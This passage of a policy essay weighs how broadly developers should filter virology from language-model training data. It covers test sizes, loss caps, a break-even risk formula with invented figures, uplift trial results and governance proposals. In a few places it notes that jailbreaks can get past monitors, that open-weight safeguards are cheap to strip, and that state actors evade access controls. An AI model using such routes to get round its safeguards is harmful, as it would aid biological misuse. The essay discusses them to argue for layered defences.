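A small test is more likely to miss a loss in accuracy, so it favors a developer who wants to filter aggressively. The high school and college biology sections of MMLU together have about 450 questions, and a team that chose them in good faith, for convenience, would still have about a 50% chance of approving a filter that causes a 5-point loss.

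Trying several filters makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer tests six, each with a true loss of 5 points, on 450 questions. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one filter passes would be 99%. They are not independent, because all six comparisons use the same unfiltered model and questions, but the chance would still be well above the 51% for a single filter.

The rule is also too strict for very large tests. On a test of 20,000 questions, a filter that lowered the score by one point would usually fail, even if it removed most of the hazardous knowledge.

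### A cap on the loss for each group of users

The developer could instead decide beforehand that no group of users may lose more than, say, 5 percentage points, and accept a filter only if the tests rule out a larger loss with 95% confidence. The developer would then benefit from a bigger test, because a filter that causes no loss would pass 23% of the time with 100 questions, 61% with 450 and 99% with 2,000.

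Testing several groups is expensive. If a harmless filter has an 80% chance of passing for each of five groups, it has only a 33% chance of passing for all five. To raise that to 80%, the developer would need about 1,350 questions per group, or roughly 6,700 in total. If each question cost as much as one in WMDP, the test would cost around $300,000. Most academic teams couldn't afford that, but a company training a frontier model easily could.

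Deciding how high the cap should be is much harder. Virologists ask about the material the filter removes, so a 5-point cap would probably rule out any filter that removed much virology. A developer could set a higher cap for virologists, but the rule would then protect them less than everyone else. It might be better to apply the cap to the loss that remains after any remedy, such as a search tool or a restricted document store, so that a developer who wants a broad filter has to give the affected scientists another way to get help.

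Caps on loss also don't measure what the filter achieves, so a developer could stay within every cap while removing a good deal of useful biology and hardly any hazardous knowledge. Caps make more sense as limits on a choice the developer makes on other grounds.

### Weighing expected harm against lost benefit

Those grounds could be a comparison of costs and benefits. Imagine widening the filter in steps. The harm that each step can be expected to prevent is

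p × r × D

where

- p is the probability that the unfiltered model would bring about a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened
- r is the share of that probability that the step removes
- D is the size of the harm if the catastrophe happens

The developer keeps widening the filter as long as p × r × D is greater than the benefit that the next step would cost, and stops when the two are equal. Equivalently, a step is worth taking if p is above a break-even value:

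break-even p = lost benefit / (r × D)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and the developer can widen the filter four times.

| Step (invented figures) | Share of the risk it removes | Benefit it costs | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter to narrow | 20% | $1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Narrow to moderate | 10% | $5 million | 1 in 20,000 |
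| Moderate to broad | 5% | $20 million | 1 in 2,500 |
| Broad to very broad | 2% | $100 million | 1 in 200 |

If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm without a filter is $100 million. Moving from the narrow filter to the moderate one prevents $10 million of that harm and costs $5 million, so the developer should do it. Moving from the moderate filter to the broad one prevents $5 million and costs $20 million, so the developer should stop at the moderate filter.

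Changing only p changes which filter, if any, is best. If p is 1 in a million, no filter is worth having. At 1 in 100,000 the narrow filter is best, at 1 in 1,000 the broad one, and at 1 in 100 the very broad one. Informed people could easily disagree about p by a factor of 100 or more, a range wide enough to include most of the options in this example.

The formula alone therefore can't determine which filter to use, but it shows what someone must believe to prefer one. A developer who chose the broad filter here would be assuming that p is at least 1 in 2,500, and outsiders could ask for the reasons behind that assumption.

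The other terms are uncertain too. Nobody knows how to convert a lower WMDP score into r, because a one-third cut in above-chance accuracy could mean a much larger or smaller cut in risk. The lost benefit may also include lives, since a broad filter that slows vaccine research could make a natural pandemic worse.

Adding up benefits could also justify making the model nearly useless to virologists in exchange for a small gain in safety for everyone. Combining the two approaches would prevent this. The developer would rule out any filter that pushes a group's loss above its cap, then use expected harm to choose among the rest.

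### Precaution and marginal risk

Some people would rather not rely on an estimate of p. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argues that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI can do, so it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes even if nobody knows when they might happen. Her concern was data for specialised biological models, not the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude, so applying her argument to language models extends it.

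When p is very uncertain, it makes sense to err on the side of filtering too much, because that mistake is easier to correct. A developer who filtered too much can train the model further on the missing text, but one who filtered too little has to rely on unlearning, which is easy to reverse. And once a company has released a model's parameters, it can't take them back.

However, precaution alone isn't enough to decide where to stop filtering. Every broader filter removes a little more risk, so a developer worried only about the worst case would remove most of biology. Pannu avoids this by asking for restrictions on a narrow set of data, but choosing that set still requires judging which risks are large enough to matter.

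*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other tools. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. It treats the added risk as minimal if an open model only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with these alternatives.

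This is the right way to define p, since a filter can't prevent a catastrophe that would have happened without the model. But the definition can mislead when every developer applies it separately. Suppose ten companies each decide not to filter because the other nine offer the same knowledge. Each is right that filtering only its own model wouldn't prevent the harm, but filtering all ten could.

Small increases in risk can also add up, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 10%, the risk would end up 2.6 times as high as it was at the start. They recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

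This approach is also harder to apply to filtering, because a developer has to choose the filter before pretraining, often well before release, and may not know which rival models will be available by then. The developer therefore has to use a forecast of those models for the comparison.

### What changes the safety benefit

The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because developers must consider what a well-resourced user could get out of it after modifying it. Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research organisation RAND. Her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. She described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost".

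Filtering lasts longer than those safeguards, and Tse and colleagues recommend it. But their claim that it does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks is too strong, since filtering with O'Brien and colleagues' term list lowered MMLU scores.

The share of risk that a filter removes, r, is lower when the missing knowledge is cheap to restore. The relevant cost is the most capable attacker's, because one group could restore the knowledge and share the new model, which everyone else could then download for almost nothing. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards, which a professional team could strip from a model before publishing it for people who couldn't have done so themselves.

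A developer can make recovery harder. When Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with training a 1-billion-parameter model to predict medical text badly, the model needed over 20 times as much medical text to recover as it did after filtering alone. In the invented example, a method like this would raise r at every step and lower the break-even probability. It could also add to the loss for legitimate users, so the developer would have to measure both effects.

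Search tools reduce both the benefit of filtering and the loss to scientists, so their overall effect depends on whether scientists or attackers search better.

Unfiltered rival models reduce both the harm that a filter prevents and the benefit that it sacrifices, because attackers and scientists can switch to them. Suppose that 90% of would-be attackers would switch. The moderate filter in the example would then prevent only a tenth as much harm, and its break-even probability would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. If switching by scientists also eliminated 90% of the lost benefit, the break-even probability would return to 1 in 20,000. But scientists might well find it harder to switch than attackers, since a hospital may have approved only one provider and attackers have no such constraint.

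### How much models help an attacker

This matters only if models give an attacker useful help. The best public experiment on that question is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model a dual-use virology workflow. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

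Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Treating this result as proof that models don't help would repeat the mistake behind the "no significant drop" rule. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Even if models had doubled the success rate, a trial this small would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

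Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was larger and significant. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked across the tasks.

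The team then combined the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before seeing the data. The result suggests that access to a language model multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because p depends on how much the model adds to what people could do anyway, the relevant figure is the change from the baseline success rate. That change is an increase of about 40% at the central estimate and 162% at the top of the range, but a decrease at the bottom. Even the best experiment available therefore leaves this part of p very uncertain, and there is further uncertainty about how closely success at a few laboratory tasks resembles success in an attack.

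The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without access increasingly believed models would have helped.

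Removing facts from a model would have made little difference if people mainly lacked hands-on skill, but more if they mainly lacked accurate technical advice that a better model could provide. The trial can't settle this, because nobody in it used a filtered model. Adding a third group with a filtered model would show how much filtering reduces the help a novice gets. The same trial could measure the loss to legitimate users, since students learning laboratory work are novices too.

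The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer evidence comes mostly from developers' own reports. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a threat assessment that Anthropic published in September. Between December and August, the company had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent to study them. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are associated with serious dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls, but not as evidence that Claude was creating an imminent biological threat.

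These cases show that capable people want to use the models, but not how much the models helped them. These users also differ from the novices in the trial. A researcher with state support probably has the relevant papers and can give them to a filtered model or train an open-weight model on them. Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow down a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Filtering therefore probably hinders people with little expertise the most, and the trial found that the models gave such people at most a modest benefit.

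Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey is a reason to take the risk seriously, but "meaningfully" could mean almost any value of p, so it doesn't help much in choosing a filter.

### Whether monitoring makes filtering redundant

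One objection to filtering is that, even with a perfect filter, a model that can search the web and reason about what it finds could still give an attacker the missing information. To prevent this, the developer has to monitor what the model does or train it not to help. If those safeguards work, the argument goes, the model might as well have the knowledge, so that legitimate scientists can use it.

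This argument is serious when applied to closed models with search tools, where filtering may add little protection but still make the model less fluent in virology. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor.

The usual reply is that different safeguards fail in different circumstances. A jailbreak may get past a monitor, but it can't extract facts the model never learned. A thief who copies a closed model's parameters avoids the monitor but still gets a filtered model. RAND's Guerra argues that people will find ways around any single safeguard, and her team recommends several layers, including controls on access to information and materials, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response to an attack.

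How much filtering adds to a monitor depends on whether the same people get past both. Suppose a monitor misses 5 of every 100 harmful attempts. If filtering independently defeats half of those, 2.5 remain. But the people who get past a good monitor may also be the most likely to supply their own documents. If filtering defeats only a tenth of their attempts, 4.5 remain, and scientists lose just as much as in the first case.

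The reply is therefore correct that filtering isn't redundant, but it doesn't show that a broad filter is worthwhile in a closed model. A narrow filter would still limit what a thief could obtain, though stronger security against theft would weaken the case for even a narrow filter.

### Who decides now

Developers currently decide mostly for themselves. Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. Rathi and Radford report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most frontier companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists filtering among the common ways its members limit what models can do.

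A virologist cannot learn from any of this what a particular company removed. Even Chen and colleagues, who published more than most, did not report the share of documents removed or results for different groups of users. An outsider could not tell from their post whether a given version of Claude was trained on filtered text.

Developers of open-weight models also decide how to release them. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before other users gained access, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this would also be a good time to ask virologists and doctors what the model does badly. Changing the filter would be expensive by then, but before publishing the weights the developer could still train the model on harmless material that the filter had removed.

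*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists training data curation as an unsolved problem. A regulator would therefore find it hard to require a particular filter, but could require developers to explain the one they chose.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a step towards this. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the code lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure that may be appropriate. A developer can sign the code without filtering out any biology data if it controls the risk in other ways.

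Signatories also set their own standards for acceptable risk. The safety commitments for the most advanced models, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, require a company to specify its criteria, judge whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it to an acceptable level before proceeding, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

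The code draws on both precaution and marginal risk. Its safety chapter recognises a role for the precautionary principle where scientific data don't allow a complete assessment. It also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model anyone can already download. The chapter encourages companies to develop methods that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful biomedical abilities. But none of the ten safety commitments, as the Future of Life Institute summarises them, limits how much of these abilities can be lost or addresses how the loss affects different users.

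The public may not see the reasoning either. Companies send a report on each of these models to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees them, and publish summaries "as necessary". Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, the AI Office can request a model's technical documentation, and companies that build on the model receive some of it, but the chapter only encourages disclosure to the public. These provisions give a scientist no right to find out why a model is weak on a particular virus.

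In the United States, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define the narrow group of biological models that pose risks to society. She also asked Congress to have the White House science office develop a targeted framework for controlling biological data. Public bodies would then make some of the judgements that developers now make alone.

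### Biosecurity Data Levels

Pannu is also the senior author of the most detailed proposal for such controls. She, Doni Bloomfield and several colleagues published *Biological data governance in an age of AI* in *Science* in February 2026. They propose that governments restrict "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data", as Newsmax quotes them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by several of the same researchers, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from them.

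| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect organisms with cell nuclei | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Certain properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Certain properties of viruses likely to infect humans | An authority approves each use |
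| BDL-4 | Enhanced properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in humans | An authority screens users beforehand |

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. Scientists have no comparable right of appeal when a developer's filter removes their field from a language model's training data.

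The proposal covers only newly created data. Restricting data already copied around the world would achieve little, but developers would still have to decide what to do with everything published so far. Anyone could still retrain a filtered protein model cheaply on existing viral sequences. The levels describe datasets, such as sequences and laboratory measurements, so the developer of a language model couldn't use them to decide whether to keep a review article or a textbook.

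Over time, controls on new data could make filtering more durable. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues that if attackers can't obtain the data they need for fine-tuning, releasing models openly becomes less worrying. Developers might then be able to use narrower filters, which would help legitimate users.

The levels assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. The proposal acknowledges that this may be wrong, and some models already predict how well viruses function from sequences. If that works in general, the lower levels would need stricter controls, and many more researchers would face restrictions. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, also considers it an open question how broad data controls need to be. Yassif favours matching the protection to the risk over an all-or-nothing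 approach.

Emergencies are a harder case. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, suggests that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the outbreak would become. Vaccine designers were using the new data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, so even a short delay could have mattered. The exception would have to take effect quickly, perhaps automatically, with a review afterwards.

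A developer can't quickly undo the filtering of a language model's training data when an outbreak starts. In the first weeks, a filtered model that reads new papers well would be much more useful to doctors than one that relies on what it learned in training, so access to search matters for emergency planning as well as for everyday research.

### What a developer would have to publish

To judge a developer's choice of filter, an outsider would need to see both the loss and the reasons for accepting it. A useful disclosure would include:

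- the fields that the filter targets, and who drew the boundary
- the share of documents or tokens it removed at each stage of training, with an estimate of precision
- the results of paired training runs, including a second unfiltered run
- the loss for each group of users, with confidence intervals and the caps that the developer set before testing
- the remedies available to the worst-affected users, and the loss that remains after they use them
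- the amount of data and compute needed to restore the removed knowledge
- the assumed reduction in risk, and the probability of catastrophe at which the chosen filter becomes worthwhile
- the stronger and weaker filters that the developer rejected, and why

Training full-scale models both with and without filtering would be too expensive for most developers. They could instead train smaller pairs to measure how the loss changes with model size, then test whether the final model fits the trend. That would be weaker evidence than a full-scale comparison, but far better than a statement that filtering caused no significant drop.

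A company could publish most of this without helping an attacker. Naming a field reveals little, but a full list of search terms or the scores on individual hazardous questions might show someone what to look for. The company could give those details to a government body or an independent assessor and publish the assessor's conclusions.

A company may find the break-even probability the most uncomfortable item to publish, because critics could use it to argue that the company is reckless or overcautious. It would also be one of the most useful, because if two companies chose different filters, readers could see whether they disagreed about the danger, the value of the lost science, or how well the filter works.
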